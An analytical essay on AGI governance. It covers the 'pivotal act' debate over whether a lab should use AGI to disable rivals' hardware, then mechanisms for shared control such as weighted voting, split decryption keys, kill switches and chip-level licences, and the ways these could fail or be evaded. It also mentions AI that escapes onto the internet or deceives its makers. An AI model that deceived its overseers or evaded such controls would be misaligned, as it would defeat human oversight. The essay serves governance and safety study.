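Getting most of the world to agree on a limit could take years, and a dangerous AI project might finish sooner. Some people who work on AI safety have therefore argued that the first group to build a safe AGI should use it to stop everyone else without asking permission. Others want states to agree beforehand on what anyone may do with a powerful AI.

### The argument for acting alone

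Critch (2022), in *“Pivotal Act” Intentions*, set out the case for acting alone in order to reject it. He had heard it from dozens of people, at least a dozen of whom were not joking. It has three steps:

1. AGI is dangerous and could cause human extinction unless its developers align it extremely carefully.
2. If the first group to develop AGI makes it safe but lets other projects continue, one of those projects will probably build an unsafe AGI that causes extinction.
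3. Therefore the first group, once it believes it can safely give its AGI instructions, should use it to build weapons that destroy the other projects' hardware.

The weapons might be drones carrying small electromagnetic pulse (EMP) charges, which burn out electronics. Critch also counts hacking, threats and AI-generated media campaigns against competitors as ways of shutting projects down by force.

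He accepts the two premises but replaces "the group" with "the world" in the claim that letting other projects continue would be dangerous. If the world can stop them, the group doesn't have to do it alone. Before a company reaches AGI, it will probably develop other surprising abilities, which it could demonstrate to neutral, influential people who had not believed they were possible. Those people could then help bring in regulation.

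Critch is right that the conclusion does not follow. But it is much harder to reject if nobody else will stop the other projects in time, as most people who defend acting alone believe. Their argument also requires that the group would succeed. A company that destroyed the world's AI chips would make an enemy of every government, and those governments could start rebuilding the factories the next day. To make the result last, the company would have to hold off their armies or win them over.

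Other projects may not have to stop at all. A commenter on Critch's post suggested that a safe project with a large lead could instead strengthen people's defences or help governments settle disputes. The main weakness of this idea, also raised in that discussion, is that safety takes time and money, so a cautious project might lose its lead to careless ones.

### What the plan does before anyone acts

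Critch's more original claim is that planning a pivotal act does harm even if nobody carries it out. A company that intended to shut down all its competitors one day would have to hire people who tolerate a hostile attitude to the rest of the world, and other organisations would be reluctant to work with it. As the company grew, new employees who questioned the plan would look like possible traitors. If the company built a powerful AI, its staff would feel pressure to use it quickly, before a competitor could shut them down or prepare a defence.

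Employees also change jobs, so competitors would probably hear about the plan. The competitors might fear for their safety as well as their property, since a raid on a data centre could go wrong and hurt the people inside. That would give them another reason to reach AGI first and to take risks on the way. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch adds that the company's own chief executive should be nervous, because an employee willing to attack other companies for the greater good might leave with a copy of the AI on a thumb drive and use it against the company.

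These are predictions, and Critch gives no example of a company where they came true. In 2022 he thought OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic had no such plan. The prediction about racing is the least convincing, because AI companies already have strong commercial reasons to hurry. The one about rash use is more persuasive, because the plan works only while the company is ahead, so its staff would have a deadline.

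A coalition of governments could act under its members' own laws, so it would not have to recruit people willing to break them. But rival states might fear a coalition even more than they would fear a company, because its members have armies. A government that learned of a plan to disable its data centres could move them underground, speed up its own project or attack first.

### Emergency tools and who should build them

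Critch thinks humanity should develop ways to destroy AI hardware in an emergency, such as an AGI that has escaped onto the internet or a reckless national project. Burning out chips would do less harm than explosives or brainwashing campaigns. But he opposes AGI companies planning to build these tools. He expects such plans to cause fear and racing, and he points out that an AGI that designed or carried out such an attack might be deceiving its makers.

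Under his distinction, the people who can build the most powerful AI would be separate from the people who can shut AI down. An enforcing coalition that trained its own stabilizing AI would have both abilities.

In his follow-up, Critch describes an "AI immune system" that humanity might build, with a much more secure internet and a network of EMP emitters that would physically shut down any equipment that seemed to be running rogue AI. This would be a pivotal act if one institution imposed all of it, but Critch would call it a "pivotal process" if several states and companies each did part of the work, such as designing the emitters or installing them on their own territory. He considers a process safer and more practical, though he does not predict that humanity will manage it.

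Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, replied that the proposal's vagueness made it sound less frightening than it was. He asked who would run the emitters, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what they would do to countries that refused. Spreading the work across many organisations makes it harder for one group to seize the power by surprise, but a single office could still control the finished network, so somebody has to decide who gives the order to switch it on.

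### Soares and the duty of whoever is there

The most careful defence of acting alone is *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future* (Soares, 2022). Nate Soares, who then ran MIRI, was answering people who asked whether a small part of humanity should have so much control over the future. He would prefer a competent worldwide collaboration and supports more modest efforts at coordination. But that collaboration does not exist, so he thinks the task of preventing catastrophe "falls to whoever happens to find themselves at ground zero". He also doubts that a committee would handle the task well.

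Soares agrees that a small group must not decide how the future goes. He thinks permanently fixing today's moral views would be as tragic as if the Romans had fixed theirs two thousand years ago. He therefore wants the group to stabilize the world, so that nobody can destroy it with AGI, and then pass the question of what to do with the future to some healthy process that allows for moral progress. In his view, refusing to act because power is dangerous would let the world end.

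He is optimistic that the group would pass the question on, because it would have no need to rush once the emergency was over, and because the alignment researchers he knows take equality and moral humility for granted. He also argues that people who could solve alignment would have shown unusual competence and sanity, and that these qualities tend to go with a willingness to give up control.

This last argument is weak, because skill at alignment is little evidence of restraint. The researchers also may not control the AI, since their government could take it over.

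Even if the group kept its promise to hand over power, it would already have decided which projects were too dangerous, which countries could have advanced AI, and when the emergency was over. Soares writes that if the group does its job correctly, it shouldn't matter who does it. But people outside the group can't check in advance whether it will do the job correctly, so who does it matters a lot to them.

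### "Humanity should do it"

One commenter told Critch that "'Humanity should do X' is not a plan." If a few people are worried about AGI and most institutions are not, telling those few that the job belongs to the United Nations does not help if they can't make the United Nations care. The commenter denied that supporters of pivotal acts were committing a fallacy, and thought they were just much more pessimistic than Critch about persuading global institutions. People who expect persuasion to work mostly already oppose acting alone.

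Another commenter saw a trade-off between technical and political ability. A person who could build an all-powerful, aligned AI in a basement would need no political support, and a ruler who already controlled the world would need no AI. Any realistic plan needs some of both. Similarly, an enforcing coalition can manage with a weaker AI if more states cooperate.

Critch originally wrote of supporting "legitimate global regulatory efforts", and a reader objected to the word "legitimate". The reader imagined someone who developed a COVID test in 2020. Critics might say that the test doesn't work, that it has bad side effects, that the FDA hasn't approved it, or that the developer's boss won't let them make it. Calling the test "not legitimate" blurs these complaints together, as if each implied all the others. Critch called this his favourite feedback on the post and changed the phrase to "global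 regulatory efforts from a broader base of consensual actors".

The new wording is clearer, but it covers only the complaint about consent. Someone who calls a pivotal act illegitimate might also mean that it is illegal, that other countries would retaliate, that the group may have misjudged the danger, or that the group would keep its power afterwards. A treaty could make the act legal even if the group had misjudged the danger, and independent experts could check that judgment but could not make anyone give up power.

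### A rival about to deploy advanced AI

Critch and Soares write mainly about AGI developers. Haydn Belfield considers what a government should do if it has convincing evidence that a rival will probably be able to deploy advanced AI within two years and it regards this as a threat. Belfield calls this the "rival AI deployment problem" and discusses three responses: acquiescence, an agreement before deployment, and the threat of coercion.

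A state that acquiesces avoids a conflict but leaves its rival to decide how safe the AI must be and what it is for. Great powers seldom accept this kind of threat, but the United States did not attack the Soviet Union to stop it from getting the atomic bomb, and the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991 without a major war.

Coercion could mean sanctions, sabotage or military strikes. Iran's nuclear programme has faced all three. After sanctions came the Stuxnet computer worm, which destroyed many of its centrifuges, and in 2025 Israel and the United States bombed it. Belfield, writing before the bombing, warned that sanctions and sabotage tend to delay a determined state without stopping it, and that their failure creates pressure to escalate.

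Belfield therefore thinks an agreement may be the least bad option. Its first main clause would forbid deployment until the developers could prove the system was aligned, and its second would settle what the AI could be used for. States could probably agree on medical research or clean energy, but not on spreading one country's ideology. Belfield expects that even "preventing global catastrophes" would be controversial, because it might involve surveillance and interference that threatened states' security and sovereignty. Preventing a global catastrophe is the whole purpose of a stabilizing AI, so a coalition should expect hard bargaining before anyone accepts one.

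Belfield calls this negotiation a "short reflection", a play on the "long reflection" proposed by the philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill, in which humanity would first make itself safe and then take time to decide what future it wants. Soares would also stabilize the world first and leave the large questions until later. Belfield thinks states must settle some of those questions before deployment, because a rival that fears the outcome may not wait peacefully for the long reflection to begin.

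The hardest part is showing that the deploying state will keep its word. Other states could count its chips, inspect its data centres and interview its scientists, or all the states could develop the AI together. But the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning biological weapons in 1972 and then ran a large secret programme that Western intelligence failed to discover for years. An AI project could be hard to spot among the ordinary work of a large data centre. Belfield leaves open whether anyone can solve this commitment problem.

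One reader of Belfield's essay suggested that a state might negotiate in good faith if it feared that its rivals would invade before its AI made invasion impossible. That fear might lead it to sign an agreement, but it would be consenting under threat, and its rivals would have to be willing to invade.

### Whether governments can act in time

This dispute depends almost entirely on how likely governments are to reach a working agreement before someone builds a catastrophic AI. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that they have a 30 per cent chance, and that if they fail, a company that has prepared to act alone has a 10 per cent chance of preventing the catastrophe. If the company's preparations have no effect on the governments, they raise the total chance of success from 30 to 37 per cent.

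Now suppose that the preparations cause the distrust and racing that Critch describes, and so reduce the chance of an agreement to 20 per cent. The total is then 20 + (80 × 0.1) = 28 per cent, and the company would have done better not to prepare. But if governments had only a 2 per cent chance to begin with, preparing would raise the total to at least 10 per cent even if it eliminated any chance of an agreement. Critch's harms therefore outweigh the benefit of preparing only if governments have a reasonable chance of agreeing. The example leaves out the risks that the company's AI is misaligned or that the company keeps its power, both of which count against preparing.

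John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, pressed Critch to make this comparison in 2022. Wentworth believed that aiming to act alone made success several orders of magnitude more likely, even allowing for how others would react. That would give the cooperative route at most a 1 per cent chance, since no plan's chance of success can exceed 100 per cent.

In the comments on Soares's essay, Belfield argued about timing with Rob Bensinger, who had helped to edit it. Bensinger pointed out that AI went from losing to every professional at the board game Go to beating all of them in less than a year. He expected AI to go from matching the best human scientists to surpassing them in a similarly short time. He thought governments might have one year or perhaps five, while most hopes for governance seemed to depend on having about fifty.

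Belfield replied that arms control has often been much faster. Britain proposed a ban on biological weapons in August 1968 and states signed it in 1972. New START, a nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia, took about two years. Belfield concluded that two countries could agree on limits, with monitoring, in less than five years.

Belfield's examples are a little too favourable. The biological weapons treaty had no inspection system, which made Soviet cheating easier, and New START built on decades of earlier nuclear agreements. States negotiating over AI would have to invent much of the verification as they went along. Still, the examples are good evidence against the claim that governments need fifty years.

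### What governments did in 2025 and 2026

In 2022, Wentworth and Yudkowsky offered Critch gain-of-function research as a test case. In this research, scientists give viruses or other pathogens new abilities, such as spreading more easily. Scientists had demonstrated the danger and people had proposed many rules, but there was still no worldwide ban. Yudkowsky told Critch to get this research banned first. Wentworth thought that should be easier than banning dangerous AI, because everyone understands plagues and nobody has a huge economic incentive to make them worse.

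In 2025 President Trump ordered US funding agencies to pause or review gain-of-function projects, and a stricter policy followed (CIDRAP, *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*). The policy denies federal money to seven kinds of experiment, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding and be barred from new federal life-science grants for five years. The government also wants to control privately funded research, but needs Congress's approval. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long called for stricter oversight, said the policy could be too lax or too strict.

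This is a partial success for Critch's side. One government has restricted the research it pays for, five years after the start of a pandemic that some people blame on a laboratory. A delay that long would use up all the time in Bensinger's more generous estimate. A similar rule for AI would also leave most of the danger unaddressed, because private companies pay for most of the leading research.

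Critch's own proposal, to show people evidence and let them act on it, was tested more directly in 2026. About two months after Anthropic unveiled Mythos Preview, American officials were deciding who could use the company's newer models. Governments can evidently act within weeks when the company is on their own territory, but they have been much slower to set general limits.

On 29 September, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the Trump administration's name for all AI. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the accord as self-regulation in response to the most alarming run of AI safety failures yet. The one-page document calls for outside evaluators and independent board oversight, and refers only vaguely to future laws. Trump called it "morally binding". Amodei signed it but said it was only "a start".

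Evidence can also have the opposite effect from the one Critch hoped for, because an official who sees what a powerful AI can do may decide to get one first. Basu reports that Trump increasingly treats American dominance in AI as central to his legacy. Within the industry, executives linked to Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX have urged a slowdown, while the heads of Nvidia and Meta want to go ahead at full speed, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026). A public movement called Team Human is demanding an international agreement to slow AI down, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #83*.

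At a White House summit in September, Xi Jinping urged safeguards on AI while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026). The United States and China still agreed to hold a regular dialogue and to open a communication channel for AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is unclear which incidents would be serious enough to justify using the channel.

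The American Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Trump and Xi agreed in November that humans should always take part in major military decisions that involve AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). If they count an attack on a data centre as a major military action, the agreement would bar both from letting a stabilizing AI launch one by itself. But it doesn't stop either country from building AI, and Bessent also said that American companies must keep their lead and defended limits on the chips that China can buy.

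In 2022 Belfield compared AI diplomacy to nuclear arms control in early 1962, before the Cuban Missile Crisis and the US-Soviet hotline of 1963. The new channel is roughly the counterpart of that hotline. The first American and Soviet limits on nuclear weapons came nine years after the hotline, and the same delay would put the first limits on AI in 2035. The timing won't match exactly, but nine years is far longer than Bensinger thought governments would have.

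In November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a global framework to manage AI risks at the end of a summit on AI safety in Barbados. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that he told the Security Council the next day that AI was changing the world faster than institutions could adapt. Participants at the summit wanted an international initiative to keep the most advanced models under human control. But Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, also said every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms. A coalition that enforced a limit would have to deny some countries that freedom.

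Governments can almost certainly be persuaded to pay attention now, but they may well agree on too little or too late. That is a reason to prepare for an emergency, but not for a company to do so in secret. Governments that cannot yet accept a general limit might still agree on what evidence would justify shutting a project down, who would examine that evidence and who would act on it. If they published those rules early, a rival would know what to expect, and a company with a powerful AI would find it harder to claim that it had to make the decision itself.

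## Shared control: votes, split keys and off-switches

Even if governments publish rules for shutting down dangerous AI projects, whoever controls the stabilizing AI that enforces those rules could ignore them. Shared control means that no member of a group can use the AI alone. The members might vote before it acts, split the key that unlocks it, or give several governments a switch that turns it off.

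The most detailed plan of this kind is "Intelsat for AGI", from Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). It is named after Intelsat, which the United States and its allies founded in 1964 to run a global system of communications satellites. Members would develop AGI together and would not train very large models outside the project without its approval. Non-members would receive benefits if they kept to the same limit and lose all AI-related trade if they did not.

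Forethought's proposed project would have a limit to enforce and, if it succeeded, an AI powerful enough to enforce it, although Forethought did not design the project around a stabilizing AI. Forethought describes the details as "almost certainly off-base" and doesn't currently plan to develop them further. They are still precise enough to test, unlike those of most proposals for sharing control of AI.

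### Who has the votes

The project's nine founders would be the United States, the seven other countries that Forethought named as likely coalition members, and New Zealand. A country's votes would match its equity. The United States would hold 52 per cent and the other eight founders 15 per cent between them. Countries that had respected the training limit and had not attacked members would receive 10 per cent, half of it split equally and half by population. Other countries, companies and individuals could buy the remaining 23 per cent in stages, but companies and individuals would get no votes.

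A simple majority would settle ordinary decisions. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and, in Forethought's main proposal, the agreement of two-thirds of the founders as well, which means six of the nine. The draft treaty in the appendix has the longer list of major decisions:

- which company develops the AGI, and whether it may own and sell the results
- limits on the principles that the AI learns to follow
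- when to deploy a model or release its weights
- whether to turn away a willing member, and whether a non-member is in good standing
- amendments to the treaty
- enforcement of the project's agreements.

In this draft, Forethought leaves out the founders' rule and requires only two-thirds of the votes. It doesn't explain the difference, which may be an oversight, but the difference matters a great deal.

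Suppose first that all the equity carries votes. With 52 per cent, the United States can pass any ordinary decision alone, and the others can pass nothing without it. Major decisions need two-thirds, which leaves the United States 14⅔ points short, so the others can together block them. These results hold under both versions of the rules.

The versions differ on whose support the United States would need. Under the draft treaty, the extra votes could come from any country. Countries outside the founding group might hold as many as 33 percentage points of the vote, and with 15 of those points the United States could overrule all eight of its co-founders. Under the main proposal, it would also need the support of five co-founders. Under either version, the nine founders together have 67 per cent of the vote, a third of a point more than they need, so if they all agreed they could pass a major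 decision even if every other country opposed it.

The imbalance is deliberate. The plan in Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) gives other countries meaningful influence over a small number of decisions and lets the United States run the project day to day. Forethought thinks this makes American participation more likely and keeps bureaucracy down. Forethought is probably right that Washington would reject an equal vote.

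For a stabilizing AI, it is hard to define where a major decision ends. The list of major decisions includes when to deploy a model but not what to tell the model afterwards. If "enforcement" means only the general decision to enforce the limit, the founders could approve it once, and the United States could then pick every target by simple majority. To prevent this, the allies would need a clause that made each new target, or at least each new kind of target, a major decision.

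### How the United States could reach two-thirds alone

Companies' shares could change these results. Forethought does not say whether non-voting shares count towards the total used to calculate two-thirds. If they don't, the American share of the vote rises with every point a company buys. Once companies and individuals hold 22 points, 78 voting points remain, and the United States' 52 points are exactly two-thirds of them.

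The United States might start out with two-thirds of the votes, because the project would sell the 23 points to companies in stages. If unsold points don't count, only 77 points would carry votes before the first sale, and the United States would hold 67.5 per cent of them.

It is also unclear whether the 10 points for countries in good standing would carry votes. The draft treaty lists influence over decisions as a benefit for members but not for non-members. Only countries with more than 1 per cent of the investment would each have a governor on the project's board, and India's portion of the reserved equity would be only about 0.9 per cent even if every country were in good standing. If none of the 10 points carries a vote, companies and individuals would have to buy only 12 points to give the United States two-thirds of the votes.

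| Equity that votes | Voting points | American share of the vote | Extra points the United States needs for two-thirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 100 | 52.0% | 14⅔ |
| All except 22 points that companies and individuals hold | 78 | 66.7% | None |
| All except the 23 points for sale, before the first sale | 77 | 67.5% | None |
| All except the 10 points for countries in good standing | 90 | 57.8% | 8 |
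| All except those 10 points and 12 that companies and individuals hold | 78 | 66.7% | None |

Under the draft treaty, an American government with two-thirds of the vote could by itself order enforcement and amend the treaty, including the voting rules. Under the main proposal, it would need the support of five other founders to do either, however many shares companies bought.

Another fix would be to require two-thirds of all equity, voting or not, for major decisions. The United States would then always need 14⅔ points from other countries. But if companies and individuals held all 23 points on sale, only 77 points could vote, so countries with about 10⅓ points could block any major decision.

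Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes a neater rule, used by the original Intelsat. The United States began with 60.1 per cent of the votes and a guarantee that its share would never fall below 50.5 per cent. But for fourteen kinds of important decision, it also needed 12.5 points from other members, so it could not have acted alone even if its own share had grown. Canada, Australia and Japan had only 8.5 points between them, so at least some Europeans had to agree.

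Intelsat also had a rule for breaking deadlocks. If the members had not agreed on a budget, contract or launch after 60 days, the requirement fell from 12.5 points to 8.5. In practice they made most decisions unanimously, and a later agreement capped the American vote at 40 per cent. An enforcing coalition could copy this rule, but it might have hours to decide instead of 60 days, and a short deadline would reward a member that waited for the others' veto to weaken.

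The satellites were also useless without ground stations, which other governments had to build or allow the Americans to build. The United States therefore needed their cooperation whatever the voting rules were. A stabilizing AI, by contrast, could act inside a country that refused to cooperate. The closest substitute for that dependence is the chip supply chain. Forethought suggests that the allies could threaten to withhold chips or the machines that make them. That threat would be strongest before the project had filled its data centres, and would weaken as the United States stockpiled chips or learned to make its own.

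Designing a better voting rule is difficult even among friendly states. *Voting Rules in International Organizations* surveys the main systems and finds all of them unsatisfactory in some way, because it is hard to make decisions quickly while protecting each member's legitimate interests. The paper suggests quadratic voting, in which the price of a member's votes rises with the square of their number, so two votes cost four times as much as one. A minority that cared intensely could defeat a majority that cared only slightly. This might help a country trying to block an attack on its own data centre, provided it had as much to spend as the countries that wanted to attack.

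### Splitting the key

A vote restrains a government only if the government respects the result. Forethought worries that the United States might take over the data centres once the project has created AGI. It therefore wants the project to encrypt the model's weights and distribute the parts among the founders, if this is technically feasible, so that at least two-thirds of them are needed to decrypt the weights. In a footnote to *An international project to develop AGI*, another version of the same note, Forethought suggests using Shamir's Secret Sharing.

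This is a form of threshold secret sharing, which divides a secret so that a set number of people can recover it and any fewer learn nothing about it. For example, to let any two of three people recover the number 7, someone can draw a straight line that crosses the vertical axis at 7, such as *y* = 7 + 3*x*, and give each person one point on it: (1, 10), (2, 13) and (3, 16). Any two of them can redraw the line and see where it crosses the axis. One person alone learns nothing, because lines through a single point can cross the axis anywhere.

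For a threshold of six, the founders would replace the line with a curve that takes six points to determine:

*f*(*x*) = *s* + *a*₁*x* + *a*₂*x*² + *a*₃*x*³ + *a*₄*x*⁴ + *a*₅*x*⁵

Here *s* is the secret, the other coefficients are random, and each founder holds the value of *f* at a different point. Real systems use arithmetic that wraps around at a large prime, which prevents partial leaks. In practice *s* would be a short key that decrypts the weights, because the weights are enormous.

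With nine founders and a threshold of six, the United States and four allies could not unlock the model. Extra computing power would not help them recover the key from their five shares, because those shares fit every possible key equally well. Any four founders could keep the model locked by refusing to take part. The coalition could lose three shares and still unlock the model, but if it lost a fourth and had no backup, nobody could use the key again.

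The keys would distribute power much more evenly than the votes. Each founder would hold one key share whatever its equity, so six allies could unlock the model without the United States, although they could never outvote it. They would still need a copy of the encrypted weights and somewhere to run them. They might be able to get both, since half of the project's computers would be outside the United States.

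The other half would be inside it, where the keys would give much less protection. They protect a model in storage, but a computer normally needs the decrypted weights to run it. Once six founders had unlocked the model for legitimate work, American soldiers could walk into a data centre and take control of the running copy, and the founders could not take back the key they had already assembled. The company that trained the model would also have had the complete weights before anyone encrypted them, and its engineers would know how to train another.

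The founders might be able to run the model without ever assembling it by using secure multi-party computation, in which several parties calculate something together while each keeps its own data hidden. *SharedRequest* (2026), a paper on private use of language models, compares four such systems with other approaches. The four systems needed significantly more communication between computers than the others, even though they ran smaller models such as BERT-base (2018), which has about 110 million weights. A stabilizing AI would probably have thousands of times as many.

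A more practical option is a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a chip that hides code and data even from the machine's owner. Ansari (2026) reports in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that Nvidia's H100 chip already has one, but that the versions on AI chips did not yet support jobs spread across many chips, which the largest models require. Researchers have repeatedly found ways to break into a similar feature on Intel's processors.

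### Off-switches and mistaken halts

An off-switch can stop a model that has already been started with the keys. Forethought proposes "kill switches" in the project's data centres that the leaders of every founding member could access. Like the encrypted weights, these are meant to guard against a takeover by the United States, and Forethought admits that the United States might not accept them.

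The proposal doesn't specify how many leaders must agree to a halt. If any one of them can order it, the switch is hard to suppress but easy to misuse. Suppose each of the nine has a 2 per cent chance each year of halting the AI by mistake, perhaps because of a false alarm or a stolen password. The chance that none of them does so in a year is 0.98⁹, or about 83 per cent, so the chance of a mistaken halt is about 17 per cent in one year and about 60 per cent over five.

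Requiring two or three founders to agree almost eliminates these mistakes but also makes a justified halt less likely. The last column of the table assumes that the United States is trying to take over the project and that each of the other eight founders has a 30 per cent chance of noticing in time and daring to act.

| Founders needed for a halt | Yearly chance of a mistaken halt | Chance of stopping an American takeover |
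|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 94% |
| 2 | 1.3% | 74% |
| 3 | 0.06% | 45% |

Two looks like a good compromise if we assume that the founders err and hesitate independently. But a forged intelligence report could fool several governments at once, and one American threat could frighten all eight.

A mistaken shutdown would also do more harm to an enforcing coalition than to a research project, which might lose only a week's work, because a forbidden project could finish while the stabilizing AI is off. If any one of the nine founders could halt the AI, a government hiding such a project would only have to bribe, threaten or hack the weakest of them. The coalition could reduce this danger by giving different tools different switches. Any one founder might be able to halt a disabler, which attacks other people's computers, while it might take several to halt a detector, which only looks for forbidden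 projects.

Forethought also mentions a milder arrangement that Lukas Finnveden suggested. Each founder would own a fixed fraction of the project's chips and could destroy its own chips if it thought others were breaking the agreement. A founder that panicked would destroy only its own fraction. But a government that owned half the chips would still have them after everyone else had destroyed theirs.

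Any switch must also work when the people guarding the computers don't want it to. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, point out that a chip's owner controls what information reaches it, and so can block an order to stop. The reliable method is to make permission expire, so that the computers run only while they keep receiving fresh approval and the members can stop them by not renewing it.

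*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) applies this idea to American data centres. Several foreign countries would each hold a key and regularly send a signed message, and the data centres would keep running as long as enough messages arrived. If there were nine such countries and the data centres needed four messages, at least six countries would have to withhold theirs to stop the AI. This prevents one nervous or corrupt government from shutting it down, but the United States would need to win over or intimidate only four of the nine to keep it running.

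A project under one government would avoid these negotiations. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) considers an American project in which either the technical staff or the leadership could trigger an emergency pause. A board of experts, with legal authority from Congress, would have to approve steps such as training a new model or giving an AI wider permissions. The staff, leaders and experts would understand the system better than a foreign leader would, and could act faster. But they would all live under one government, which could dismiss or arrest them.

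### Sharing ownership instead

Bostrom proposes sharing control of AGI mainly through the stock market, and the off-switch is a small part of his proposal. In his open global investment model, one or more ordinary companies would develop AGI and people worldwide could buy shares in them. Foreign governments could buy shares too, perhaps up to 20 per cent for each country. Private investors could both own equity and vote, whereas in Forethought's plan companies can own equity but only countries can vote.

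He hopes this would protect the company from its own government. Seizing it would mean taking property from powerful people at home and abroad, who would have a personal reason to resist. The company could make seizure harder by placing data centres and copies of the weights in several countries. Rival states would also have a peaceful way to gain some influence over the first AGI. Because the arrangement uses existing companies and property law, it could begin without a treaty.

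Bostrom argues that such a company might even be fairer than a nationalised American project, which would exclude the 95.8 per cent of people who live elsewhere. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, when everyone has the same, to 1, when one person has everything. If Americans shared a national project equally, its worldwide coefficient would be about 0.96. The coefficient for global share ownership is perhaps 0.90 to 0.92, which is slightly more equal.

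Both figures reflect extreme inequality, though the comparison is a useful reply to anyone who assumes that government control must be more representative. Bostrom acknowledges that the richest 1 per cent own almost half of the world's wealth and that people in poor countries would have very little influence. A commenter on the post *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* thought the model could work only if existing holdings were massively diluted or redistributed, so that a few early investors did not control the votes.

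The company could also separate votes from profits. In one example, with numbers Bostrom says are only illustrative, class A shares carry one vote each, class B shares ten and class C shares a thousand. If one share in every thousand were class C and the rest were class A, the class C holders would have just over half the votes. Bostrom says that ideally both profits and votes would be spread widely, but he also suggests giving class C shares to the founders and other key parties. That could leave the public with almost no control even if it owned nearly all of the company.

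Even widely spread votes would be a poor check on a stabilizing AI. Shareholders usually elect directors and leave them to run the business, so they would seldom vote on whether to disable a particular data centre. They would also profit when the AI shut down a competitor, which gives them a reason to approve of excessive enforcement. Bostrom wants the host government to promise not to seize the company, but the government could still block the company's products and demand access to its best systems for national security.

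Bostrom proposes the model as a realistic way to reach superintelligence with less conflict, not as a way to govern an enforcer. Its most useful feature for an enforcing coalition may be that many influential people would lose money if one government took everything.

### Chips that need several signatures

A government that seized a data centre could disconnect an off-switch attached to the building, so some engineers propose building the switch into the chips. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, describes a design with thousands of tiny "security blocks" in every AI chip. Each block controls a simple operation that the chip needs. The block's allowance is zero when the chip is turned on, and every operation uses up some of any allowance added after that.

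The operation stops when the allowance reaches zero. To top up the allowance, the block generates a random number and sends it out. Whoever holds the signing key returns a signed licence for that number, and the block checks the signature. Nobody can reuse an old licence, because the next random number will almost certainly be different. Ten thousand blocks would take up less than 1 per cent of an H100, and a thief would have to disable most of them without damaging the chip.

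The design controls who may use a chip, and the members share that control by sharing the signing key. Petrie recommends a quorum, in which several independent parties must cooperate to issue a licence. *Resourced Authority* (2026), a model for governing AI agents, likewise suggests that a threshold of representatives could hold such a key. Sharing the key would correct the main weakness of Forethought's kill switches. If the United States seized the data centres, the other founders could stop the chips from working by refusing to sign.

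They would not stop at once, however. Petrie suggests making licences last for days, so that a broken internet connection does not shut everything down. A government that seized the computers just after a renewal could use the AI until the licences expired. Shorter licences would leave less time for misuse but cause more accidental shutdowns.

Petrie and colleagues propose a more flexible device, in which a second processor sits beside the AI chip inside a tamper-proof case and checks everything that goes in or out. It could block a large training run unless all or most of a group of governments had signed for it. It could also encrypt a model's weights so that only particular devices of the same kind could decrypt them. This would address the founders' problem of the running copy, because the assembled weights would never leave the cases, and the cases would erase their secrets if anyone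 broke in.

The governments would still have to decide how many signatures to require. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a companion report, starts with a simple scheme in which every state in a small group of major powers must sign any change to the chips' rules. This makes it hard for one state to use the rules against another. But a new restriction can then pass only when the least worried government accepts it, which could be too late if AI were advancing quickly.

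Every set of rules would expire after, say, three months, so that nobody could keep using an old version. If the governments could not agree on a replacement, all the chips would lock. One government could then demand concessions by refusing to sign. If it had secretly found a way around the locks on its own chips, its refusal would disable only the other governments' chips, which would put it in a much stronger position. The report therefore suggests letting a majority extend the existing rules. But if an extension needed too few signatures, a small group could secretly extend an old, looser version for its own data centres after everyone had agreed to a stricter one.

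If every government must sign a company's licence, any one of them can shut that company down. Requiring only one signature protects a country from a hostile neighbour, because the company loses its chips only if every government refuses, but it also means one friendly government could keep a dangerous project running.

Petrie and colleagues would also give chip owners a minimum that nobody could take away, which they compare to a bill of rights. For example, small groups of chips might always work, and so might models that the governments had once approved as safe. A hospital could then keep its AI even if a coalition wanted to punish its country. But nobody could reliably correct a mistake in these guarantees later, including the approval of a model that turned out to be dangerous.

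Most of this technology does not exist yet. Ansari reviewed 20 ways of governing AI through hardware and rated each on a four-point scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative". Approval of training runs by several governments ranked as speculative and had no prototype. Nobody had settled who would choose the signatories or what should happen if one of them failed to answer. Off-switches inside chips scored one step higher, as plausible but in need of research. Ansari cites an estimate that metering devices built into chips would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to spread widely. If companies began at the end of 2026, the devices would come into wide use between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

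Petrie designed the security blocks mainly to resist a secret private project with about a billion dollars, and treats a state with physical access to the chips as a more ambitious case. A coalition like Forethought's would face this harder case, because its main threat is the state that hosts half the computers. American companies also design many of the chips. To detect hidden changes, Petrie suggests inspecting the final design and taking apart a sample of finished chips. The other founders would have to do this themselves or trust someone who did.

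The signatures could also fail. Petrie would build the key for checking them permanently into the chip. This stops an attacker from substituting another key, but it also prevents the coalition from replacing the key if the matching signing key is stolen. If someone broke the mathematics behind the signatures, they could issue themselves licences. Petrie therefore recommends several kinds of block in each chip, including some that resist quantum computers and some that use no cryptography.

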